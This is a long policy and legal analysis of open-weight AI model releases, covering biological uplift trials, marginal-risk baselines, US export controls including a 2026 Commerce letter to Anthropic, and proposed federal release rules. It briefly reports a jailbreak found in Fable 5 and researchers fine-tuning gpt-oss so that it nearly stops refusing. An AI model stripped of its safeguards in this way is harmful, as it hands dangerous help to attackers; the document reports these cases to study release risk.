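The laboratory trial was also too small to detect a modest effect. By a rough calculation, its results are consistent with anything from a fall of nine percentage points in the completion rate to a rise of six. Reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 8.6% would take over 2,000 people in each group. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. How many more people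 would succeed depends on how many would without help. An increase of 1.42 times means about four more people in a hundred if 10% would finish the task unaided, but only about four more in ten thousand if one in a thousand would.

Both February trials compared mainly closed models from mid-2025 with the internet, so neither measures what an open release adds beyond what other models offer. They do give a rough idea of what open models could do for novices by spring 2026. The laboratory group could use GPT-5 for its last two weeks, and CAISI found the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable overall as GPT-5.

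Reflection AI made the comparison it needed to decide whether to release Beam. It asked 20 people without scientific training to write a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans on paper. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but most of the Kimi K3 average came from one user who scored 56. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero.

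Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift in biology. The low scores somewhat support this, because uplift can't exceed the chance of success with the model. But rare successes are easy to miss in groups of ten. Even if all ten people fail, the true success rate could still be as high as one in four. The Kimi user who scored 56 may have been lucky or unusually able, and is also the kind of person risk assessors worry about most.

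### When equivalents are already public

Developers often defend a release by saying that equivalent models are already public. Lawfare published a policy version of this argument in 2026, agreeing with the intelligence agencies of five English-speaking countries that "the genie is out of the bottle" on AI for cyberattacks. A new model adds nothing if an existing open model is equally capable, equally easy to use and equally unguarded, and the same people would use it, but each of these conditions can fail separately.

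Claims that models are equally capable should rest on their performance at the dangerous task. Beam came eighth of 13 open models on a general test of molecular biology but first on a test about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. Its lead was only 0.3 percentage points, so Reflection AI could still fairly call the models comparable, but the general ranking would have been the wrong evidence. Average scores can also mislead, because an attacker who can retry and recognise a good answer benefits from the best attempt. On one task where models used biology software, Beam ranked eleventh by average score but fifth by its best of three attempts.

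Ease of use depends on price and hardware as well as skill. In AISI's tests, a full-length run against a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek. Extra runs help if success is partly luck, but not if every run stalls at the same step. A judge accepted a few hours' difference in effort as a reason to control Karn's disk but not the book containing the same code, and the differences between models can be larger.

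Safeguards differ a great deal between open models. Beam refused 65% of the requests in a set that its testers thought a model should refuse, and ten of the other 12 models refused 36% or fewer. This makes Beam safer for casual users, but it matters much less to a skilled attacker, since Wallace and colleagues used further training to bring gpt-oss's refusals close to zero while keeping its abilities. Once somebody posts a version that doesn't refuse, others can download it without repeating the training, much as they could download PGP after a few volunteers had scanned the books.

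Open and closed models differ even more in their safeguards, but it is uncertain how much the closed models' safeguards stop. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from models despite the safeguards. They used mostly closed models from 2025, and companies have since tightened their filters.

The last condition is that the same people would use either model. According to CAISI, a month after its release Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from the main model-sharing site as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. So a new model from a well-known American company may reach many people who never tried a Chinese one. As with foreign encryption products, this wider reach makes little difference for a determined group, but it matters more for accidents such as bad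 medical advice. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that such accidents are likely to increase with the number of users.

The argument therefore often supports the claim that a release adds little, but it rarely proves that the release adds nothing. Small additions from many releases can add up to a large one.

### Ten small steps

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody uses an AI model to cause a particular disaster. Developers want to release ten open models over the next few years, each of which would raise that chance by two percentage points. A rule blocks any release that would raise the chance by more than three points compared with what is already public. All ten pass, and the yearly chance rises from 1% to 21%.

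These numbers are invented, but the pattern worries several groups of researchers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that developers who keep adding minor risks could unintentionally release an unacceptably dangerous technology. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that AI companies' safety policies are inconsistent about whether to compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that organisations have no shared baseline.

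The baseline has already moved. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by comparing it with the open models of mid-2025. By November 2026, gpt-oss and Inkling were both among the models that Reflection AI used as its baseline for Beam. On the test about dangerous pathogens, all 13 models beat the typical score of expert biologists by at least 17 points, so Beam looks ordinary compared with the other models, even though its score is remarkable compared with those of people working without a model. These scores don't show how much risk has risen, if at all, because they don't measure the probability of a disaster. But a comparison with other open models could not detect such a rise.

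One remedy is to measure every release from a fixed date. Another is to cap the total increase. The table shows both remedies applied to the invented example.

| Release | Yearly risk if it and all earlier ones come out | At most 3 points above what is already public | At most 3 points above the starting date | At most 10 points above the starting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3% | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
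| 2nd | 5% | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| 5th | 11% | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| 6th | 13% | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| 10th | 21% | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

The two remedies are the same rule with different limits. The three-point limit stops the second release, and the ten-point limit stops the sixth. Under the moving test, each verdict depends on the one before, because each release makes the next easier to approve. If the second model had stayed private, the third would have added four points to what was public and failed.

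The main objection to a fixed baseline is that it forbids releases that add no risk. Suppose a foreign developer publishes a model that raises the risk from 1% to 21%. An American company then wants to publish an equivalent, and all four conditions from the argument about equivalents hold. A fixed baseline would block the American model because the risk is 20 percentage points higher than at the starting date, even though blocking it would protect nobody. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, similarly warns that fixed standards could handicap careful developers if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, but it concedes that moving standards may allow "risk creep".

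A regulator could meet this objection by capping the total risk that releases add, instead of the overall level of risk. The American equivalent would add zero to that total. If other releases each added two points, the fifth would still reach a ten-point cap. Releases by foreign developers outside the regulator's control would not count toward the cap, but the regulator would need to publish the overall level of risk too, so that nobody took an unused allowance to mean that overall risk was low.

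This kind of cap would give every developer a reason to hurry, because the first to release would use up the allowance even if their models were less useful than later ones. It also depends on measuring small additions accurately. If detecting a two-point change takes thousands of volunteers, a regulator will usually have to rely on test scores and expert judgement, and a series of slightly low estimates would defeat the cap. A fixed capability level, such as OpenAI's "High", is cruder but easier to check, and it would stop any model that reached it, whatever competitors had already released.

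Some critics reject the comparison. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* says that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for putting everyone's lives at risk, and that developers should cooperate to avoid unacceptable risks. This is a fair criticism of an industry that could agree on limits. It is less useful to a single developer deciding whether to release a model, since withholding an exact duplicate of one already available does not reduce the danger. But the decision can affect other developers, and GovAI warns that one company's lower standards may lead many others to lower theirs.

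### Bringing a capability forward

Many releases only make a capability public some months before another developer would have. If a release adds two percentage points to the chance that each attempt succeeds, and there are ten attempts a year, it causes 0.2 extra successes a year on average. If an equivalent foreign model will appear in six months anyway, the release causes extra successes only during those six months, or 0.1 on average. These figures are invented too.

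The expected harm from a release depends heavily on when the foreign model is forecast to arrive. If there is a 70% chance that it arrives in six months and a 30% chance that it takes two years, the average head start is 11.4 months. That is nearly twice the most likely figure of six months, and the expected harm nearly doubles as well. Developers who assume that a competitor will arrive on schedule will tend to underestimate what their release adds.

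Delaying an open-weight release by several months can also help prevent attacks after the release. AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools. If six months of repairs lowered the success rate of every later attempt by one percentage point, and there were ten attempts a year, the repairs would prevent 0.1 successful attacks a year for as long as they held. If defenders don't use the delay, it prevents only the attacks that would have happened during it. Some defenders also need the open weights to study a model or adapt it to their own systems, so a delay hinders their work.

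Thinking Machines suggests that a developer first offer a model through a monitored service, then let vetted defenders fine-tune it, and publish the weights only when the evidence supports doing so. A regulator could ask for the same steps when a release would only make a capability available sooner, because they would delay the release by a few months without preventing it.

An expected foreign model should count only if it would appear whether or not the American company releases its own. Developers can build on one another's open weights, so an American release may speed up the foreign model that the company cites as inevitable. Two developers can also each cite the other's plans to justify going first, so both release sooner than they would have if each had expected the other to wait.

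## What US export law now reaches in AI

The United States has never had an export rule aimed at developers who publish model weights. It had a rule for unpublished weights from January 2025 to November 2026, but BIS never enforced it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and sent Anthropic a letter to stop foreigners from using two closed models. That letter matters to open-weight developers because their weights are also unpublished until release.

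### The weights control of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the control in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule dealt mainly with AI chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the Commerce list, for the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The entry applied to models that had taken at least 10^26 operations to train, which would take ten thousand processors, each doing 400 trillion operations a second, about nine and a half months.

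The entry did not cover published weights, regardless of how much computing power was used to train them. BIS reasoned that the benefits of letting people publish weights outweighed the risks for the time being, and that open models had so far been less capable than the best closed ones. Both reasons could stop being true. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives a more practical reason, which is that nobody can contain weights after they are published. That is a good reason not to control the copies, but it doesn't explain why the first posting should be exempt.

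*The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the exclusion for leaving most open-source development outside the controls. The exclusion also treated releasing weights publicly more leniently than sharing them with a few people, as the general exclusion for published material does.

The exclusion did not cover a private fine-tuned version of a public model, which could come under 4E091 if it reached the threshold of 10^26 operations. Few such versions would have reached it. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, one of the biggest open models of 2024. Even if those operations counted toward the total, a company fine-tuning the model would have had to add another 6.2 × 10^25, more than Meta used to train it.

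### Rescinded or merely unenforced

Accounts disagree about what happened to 4E091. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded in May 2025, while Reddie, correctly at the time, described the entry in June 2026 as one that BIS was not enforcing.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's compliance deadlines, Commerce told its staff not to enforce it. In one version of its press release, Commerce "announced" a rescission, and in another it "initiated" one. Commerce later told GAO, Congress's auditor, that it had only begun rescinding the rule. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO concluded that the rule remained legally in effect and that the policy of not enforcing it was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress.

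In February 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent the White House budget office a final rule to rescind parts of the framework, but it withdrew the rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal rescission came in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November and ended the weights control after 22 months as law.

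Unpublished model weights in the United States are no longer on the Commerce Control List, but they are still subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore require a licence for a particular user or use.

### The letter to Anthropic

BIS can tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export by sending it an is-informed letter. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment, and the government does not publish it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. They usually concern specific customers who may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction.

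The letter to Anthropic followed a report from a researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researcher had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the model or withdraw it. Anthropic said that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also had.

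Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. He forbade the company to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to its two top models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company could not tell its customers' nationalities, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

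The next day, Saturday, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use and share them. Foreign customers who had lost access to Fable 5 on Friday could therefore download GLM-5.2 instead. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call the release the market's reply and say its timing was no coincidence. But Z.ai can't have built the model overnight, so the order can have affected only the launch date and the marketing.

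On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick to ask whether open-weight models that "remain unrestricted and in public use" had the same or similar capabilities, and whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). These questions were in effect about foreign availability and marginal uplift, because switching off Fable 5 protected nobody from the danger if GLM-5.2 could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 could.

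Lutnick eased the order on 26 June with a second letter, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes. The letter let "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, and Anthropic's own foreign employees could use it again too. The restriction on Fable 5 stayed in place. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

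Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick had withdrawn the controls on both models by 1 July, citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by them. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and address security problems. Commerce didn't publish a standard that would let other developers predict whether they would get a similar letter.

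### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach or aid military-intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the order also covered Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but says there was no precedent for using this section to restrict every foreign person.

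The best defence of the order's breadth applies only to Anthropic's customers. The company could not tell their nationalities, and a ban limited to a few countries would not stop a Russian intelligence officer who lied about where he was. But the order also covered Anthropic's own Canadian engineers, whose nationality the company knew.

Lutnick also cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce can impose such a control by informing a person that they need a licence, but it first has to identify the technology through a process that involves several agencies and public comment. The four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed this process and, if not, what entitled it to skip it. The section gives Commerce power only over technologies that have been through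 the process, although Commerce could argue that an interim control is useless if it has to wait for public comments.

Both grounds also assume that a model is an item subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown says this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, and not just its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Under the EAR, technology is always information about some other item. Lutnick didn't name one, so nobody can work out whether the controlled product "requires" Fable 5.

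### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When someone uses a hosted model, the company's computers receive a question and send back an answer, but the weights stay on those computers. To restrict this use, BIS had to treat the exchange as an export or, if the user was a foreigner inside the United States, as a release of technology.

BIS's earlier statements suggest the opposite. In 2016 it said that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, it took the view that customers who use software over the internet without receiving the technology or source code do not receive an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its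 members thought BIS lacked the power to do this.

Harvard Law Review considers the reply that access to a model might amount to a transfer because of distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the EAR let companies give object code to foreigners inside the country, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to something like source code. The reply is also too narrow, since it might justify limits on customers who send millions of questions but not on a lawyer in Toronto who asks about a contract and isn't copying the model.

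Under a stronger theory, the export is the model's answer. Rozenshtein points out that an answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. The company sends the answer to the user, so the theory applies even if the weights stay on the company's servers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test of this idea by the Law Reform Institute. With help from an ITAR specialist, the institute asked models from four American developers straightforward questions about several kinds of military equipment. Every model produced information that the ITAR would probably control in at least one category, though nobody built the equipment to check that the information was right.

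The same article argues that such answers are not "published" just because the model is open to the public. Each answer goes to one person, and it may combine scattered public facts into something new, as Howard Morland did in his hydrogen bomb article. This reading of the rules is plausible, but it supports a narrower control than Lutnick's, one that would require a licence for answers containing controlled information but not for the lawyer's contract. To justify a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the two kinds of answer, and the company and the government disagreed about whether they could.

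BIS's public rule on remote access that November avoided the problem by controlling shipments of chips across borders, which are exports on anyone's reading. BIS was worried about Chinese companies renting advanced chips in other countries, so it required a licence for sending chips to overseas data centres that supply significant computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

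### The lawsuit and the Berman Amendment

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-software company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government in Washington, D.C., on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argued in its complaint that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws.

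The case ended without a ruling when Legion dropped its suit after access had returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented the company. Karn's and Bernstein's cases also ended after the government relaxed the rules they were fighting. If a developer got a similar letter today, neither it nor the government would have a decision to rely on.

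Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials". The phrase comes from the Berman Amendment of 1988, which limits the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the sanctions law in Virgil Griffith's case. The act lets the president ban trade with a country, but under the amendment the ban cannot cover the import or export of informational materials, such as books, films and recordings. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington relied on the amendment to block the first Trump administration's ban on downloading TikTok, reasoning that people use the app to share such material.

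The Export Control Reform Act has no equivalent to the Berman Amendment, probably because controlling technical information is a large part of what export law is for. A clause protecting all information on paper would free missile blueprints from control. The Berman Amendment itself excludes material that the export statute of the time already controlled for national security. Export law instead protects public information through BIS's definition of "published".

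That protection is weaker than the Berman Amendment because BIS can change its own definition, as it did for gun files in 2020, while only Congress can repeal the amendment. But the amendment probably would not have helped Legion much, even if a judge had agreed that Fable 5 was informational material, because Lutnick relied on the export statute.

The amendment could matter more for open weights if the Treasury Department tried to use sanctions against them. Treasury reads the exemption as covering material that already exists, and a weights file is finished before anyone downloads it, whereas a hosted model generates each answer on request. But a judge might doubt that weights belong with books and films, since nobody can read them. The dispute over whether weights are speech is similar, and Michel Paradis's comparison with a compact disc would help a developer here too.

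### A letter before an open release

Suppose an American developer announces that it will post a new model's weights in two weeks, and BIS sends it an is-informed letter the next day. The developer could not raise most of Anthropic's objection about hosted access, because users abroad would receive the weights themselves, which Rozenshtein calls the "cleanest fit" for export controls. The letter could also restrict what the developer does before the release, such as sharing the file with foreign employees or with testers in London.

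The developer would argue instead that BIS cannot control the posting. Section 744.22 covers only items subject to the EAR, and both section 734.7 and BIS's 2011 answers suggest that a first public posting takes the weights outside the EAR. BIS could reply that the exclusion covers only what is already public, and that the weights are not yet public when the letter arrives.

The developer's reading of the law is the better one, but relying on it would risk prosecution, because exporting without a licence can be a crime. A letter from the Commerce Secretary would make it much easier for prosecutors to prove that the developer acted wilfully.

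So a letter could probably stop a release for a while even if it was unlawful. Most companies would wait and negotiate, as Anthropic did, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the usual court review of agency action. A developer could still claim that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the First Amendment. Its constitutional claim would be stronger than Anthropic's because the letter would block publication, with no deadline or prompt court review. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections.

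A letter is nearly useless once the weights are public, so an official worried about an open model has a strong incentive to act early, when there is the least evidence of what the model can do.

Such a letter looked unlikely in August 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, suggested that the government opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). But the administration had also opposed controls on closed models in general until it sent Anthropic a letter.

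### The voluntary review

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review, in which developers could let the government examine a new model's hacking abilities for 30 days before release. The order stated that the government did not intend to license models. Officials had until 1 August to work out the details.

News came in August that the government's AI risk review would leave out open-weight models. The exclusion is strange if the review is meant to find dangerous abilities before release, since nobody can recall published weights. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the review should cover them, and that the government also needs a way to ban models that fail. The article quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that a ban would stop only legitimate American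 companies and researchers, because everyone else would download the weights anyway. That is true of weights that are already public or come from a foreign developer, but not of an American model that the government reviews before anyone outside the company has a copy.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the administration had still not released the framework for the review and that it was unclear which models it covered. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, which is a fair description for companies with closed models, since they now know that Commerce may send a letter if they refuse a request. Open-weight developers avoid the review but have no assurance that Commerce won't send them a letter.

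### What officials can still control

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), the lawyer Joe Khawam accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still reduce the danger, but only at the right chokepoints. Current law offers a few possible ones.

Unpublished model weights are the most obvious target of US export controls on AI. Officials can restrict who sees a file before its release, and those restrictions also apply to anyone who steals it.

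Large open models need expensive processors, so the November rule's chip controls could make it harder for Chinese companies to run one at scale or train it further. They would not affect a small group that rents a few processors or runs a smaller model on a laptop. Chip controls therefore address concerns about rival states much better than concerns about terrorists.

Officials could also apply export controls to companies that run open models for paying customers. Just Security's article on model outputs argues that a company that develops a closed model and offers it to users is the exporter of any controlled information in the answers. The article sets open weights aside, but by the same reasoning an American company that hosts someone else's open model and sends a missile design to a customer in Iran would be exporting the design. That answer would not count as public just because anyone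 can download the model. The customer could get around the control by running the model himself, if he had the hardware and skill.

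## Release rules that could survive in court

Officials can use export law to hold up an open release, but the law gives the developer no deadline, no published standard and little access to a court. Since June 2026, members of Congress and AI companies have proposed rules specifically for AI models. None had become law by early December. Such a rule must specify which releases it covers, what danger justifies stopping one, who makes that judgement and how quickly, and how a developer can contest it. Earlier disputes have tested most of these choices.

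### What Congress is considering

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June. Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July, and Trahan has since revised it without him. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill in September. They had published no text, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports the terms that aides gave to Reuters.

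OpenAI published a blueprint in June, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews. Anthropic's confidential draft leaked in October. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and released draft text on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act followed a day later.

| Proposal | Before a release | How the government could stop it |
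|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs approval | By withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test the model, which must meet federal standards | The Commerce Secretary can block it |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The developer publishes a risk report, and outside verifiers assess the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary can issue a temporary emergency order |
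| Senate draft | Developers have a duty to design against catastrophic risks | The government can block it, and the company can sue |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators periodically assess the developer and its models | Commerce must persuade a federal court |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A federal centre tests the model | The centre has no power to stop it |

Some critics say that the SAFE AI Act would make developers get permission to publish. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that MONITOR requires approval before release, while SAFE lets the Commerce Secretary block a release. The criticism therefore fits MONITOR but is overstated for SAFE. The difference would be small, however, if developers had to wait for the government to finish its tests, because a developer who can't publish until an examiner has raised no objection effectively needs permission.

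Judges look at how a scheme works, whatever it is called. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that could only send distributors notices about objectionable books. The distributors withdrew the books anyway, and the Court treated the notices as a prior restraint.

The SAFE sponsors describe part of their bill more narrowly. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs's office promises "targeted emergency authority" against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. According to Hashim and colleagues, that authority would begin almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the act would mainly provide emergency authority.

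### Weights, code or papers

A rule that covers research papers or training code is the hardest to defend. Under *Junger*, the First Amendment protects source code in the Sixth Circuit, and the Justice Department's lawyers concluded in 1978 that the government could not require private scientists to get a licence for their own cryptographic ideas. A rule that covers weights is easier to defend in court. It is also more useful, because having the weights saves a user most of the cost of building a large model.

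The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) regulates "deploying" a model, which means making it available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This definition covers posting weights but not publishing a paper about the model. It has no "ready to run" test, so a developer could not avoid it by posting raw weights next to a link to conversion software, the way designers of gun files can avoid section 734.7(c).

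The bill is also clearer than the EAR about outside testers, because it does not count giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it as deployment. A company that first offers a hosted model and later posts the weights may have made a "substantial modification", which would require a new risk report. Requiring a new report suits a staged release, because the danger changes when users can retrain the model.

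### Computing power as a trigger

The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that recent state laws use the same figure. A developer can work out in advance whether a model will exceed this threshold. Because the threshold does not depend on what the model writes, a court is unlikely to call it a rule about content.

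But the computing threshold is a poor measure of danger, as the supercomputer thresholds were. The bill tells a new Commerce official to review the figure at least every two years and consider more efficient training methods, but the official may only raise it. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger needs to be able to fall as well, because if better methods produce the same dangerous ability with a tenth of the computing, the old figure will be too high. The drafters may have had the old computer thresholds in mind, which rose for years because officials were trying to exempt machines that had become common.

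A rule triggered by a model's tested capabilities tracks the danger more closely than one triggered by the amount of computing, but it is harder to defend in court because a test based on the model's answers may count as a rule about content. The FRONTIER Act uses both triggers. The amount of computing determines which developers have duties, and the Secretary must make a written finding of danger before stopping a model. This arrangement is sensible because a harmless developer wrongly caught by the computing threshold has to do some paperwork but can still release its model.

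The bill counts the original training run together with any later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Under a literal reading, a small company that fine-tunes somebody else's very large open model could become a frontier developer and have to publish its own risk report. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball also treats whoever fine-tunes a model as its developer. That makes sense for someone who trains a model to design pathogens, but much less sense for a clinic that adapts one to write appointment letters.

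The bill's strictest duties depend on a developer's revenue and spending as well as its computing. Only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must retain an outside verifier. A well-funded newcomer could publish the weights of a very large model without a verifier, even though nobody can reverse such a release.

### What counts as already available

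Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. One way a model can create such a risk is by giving help that is "not publicly available" with a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapon. The definition excludes information that people can get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model).

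So a textbook counts as part of the baseline for information, but another company's chatbot does not. This answers the small-steps problem, because a developer cannot point to last year's models to show that this year's adds little. But the drafting leaves a gap, because the rule that other models don't count appears only in the exclusion, which is about *information*, while the main definition is about *assistance*. A developer could argue that a downloadable foreign model already makes the assistance publicly available. Commerce would answer that this reading defeats the purpose of the exclusion. Congress could settle the matter by adding a few words.

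A baseline that excludes AI models also makes it harder to deal with equivalent foreign models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so an American developer will often be able to cite one as an equivalent. Exporters could win with this argument under the Export Administration Act of 1979, but the 2018 Act no longer guarantees that.

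Courts have disagreed about controls on information that is already available. In *Edler* the Ninth Circuit said that wide availability in the United States was no constitutional defence, and in Karn's case Judge Richey would not consider foreign availability. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights reviewed British injunctions that stopped newspapers from printing the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former intelligence officer. It accepted the first injunctions, but held that keeping them in force after the book was published in the United States violated freedom of expression, because the information was no longer secret.

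A release rule could combine the two baselines. It could first compare a model with what people can do without AI to decide whether the release needs scrutiny, and then let the developer show that an equivalent model is already public. The developer would have to show this with test results on the dangerous task itself, from versions of both models trained to stop refusing.

### Who judges the danger, and how quickly

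SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies, while MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organisations. Anthropic's draft also relies on outside evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the developer could pay the evaluators if the payment does not depend on the result. The evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

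*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), a critique of the draft, points out that evaluators could certify themselves. It quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A judge could therefore give a lot of weight to an evaluator who reports a danger in a paying client's model, but much less to one who finds nothing wrong.

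The FRONTIER Act would license the outside verifiers and require evidence of their independence from the industry, but the Commerce Secretary would still decide whether to stop a model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says that the bill's emergency orders are the only way any federal official may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder for Commerce to send another letter like the one Anthropic received. But Lutnick based that letter partly on the danger from foreign intelligence services, and a future Secretary could argue that the bill's limit does not cover that reason.

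A deadline forces the government to decide, but its effect depends on what happens when officials miss it. The encryption rules that Bernstein fought set no deadline for the president, so an application could wait indefinitely. The 1979 Act instead ended the licence requirement if Commerce answered a foreign-availability claim too late. OpenAI's blueprint would similarly let a developer release its model if the federal testing centre has not finished in time. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the testing requirement would bind developers only to the extent that the centre has enough staff to keep up.

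Automatic release is a reasonable default for a hosted model, because the company can switch it off if a late test finds a problem. If a backlog at the testing centre delayed tests on a model's weights, automatic release could be a mistake that nobody can correct. A rule for weights could instead let officials ask a judge for a short extension if they explain what remains to be tested. The developer would still know the latest date for a decision, and the government would have to justify any delay.

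### Proving the case to a judge

Vagle wants any licensing regime for weights to include speech protections. The obvious model is *Freedman*, which requires officials to go to court promptly and prove their case there. Mark and Scher also analyse restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint.

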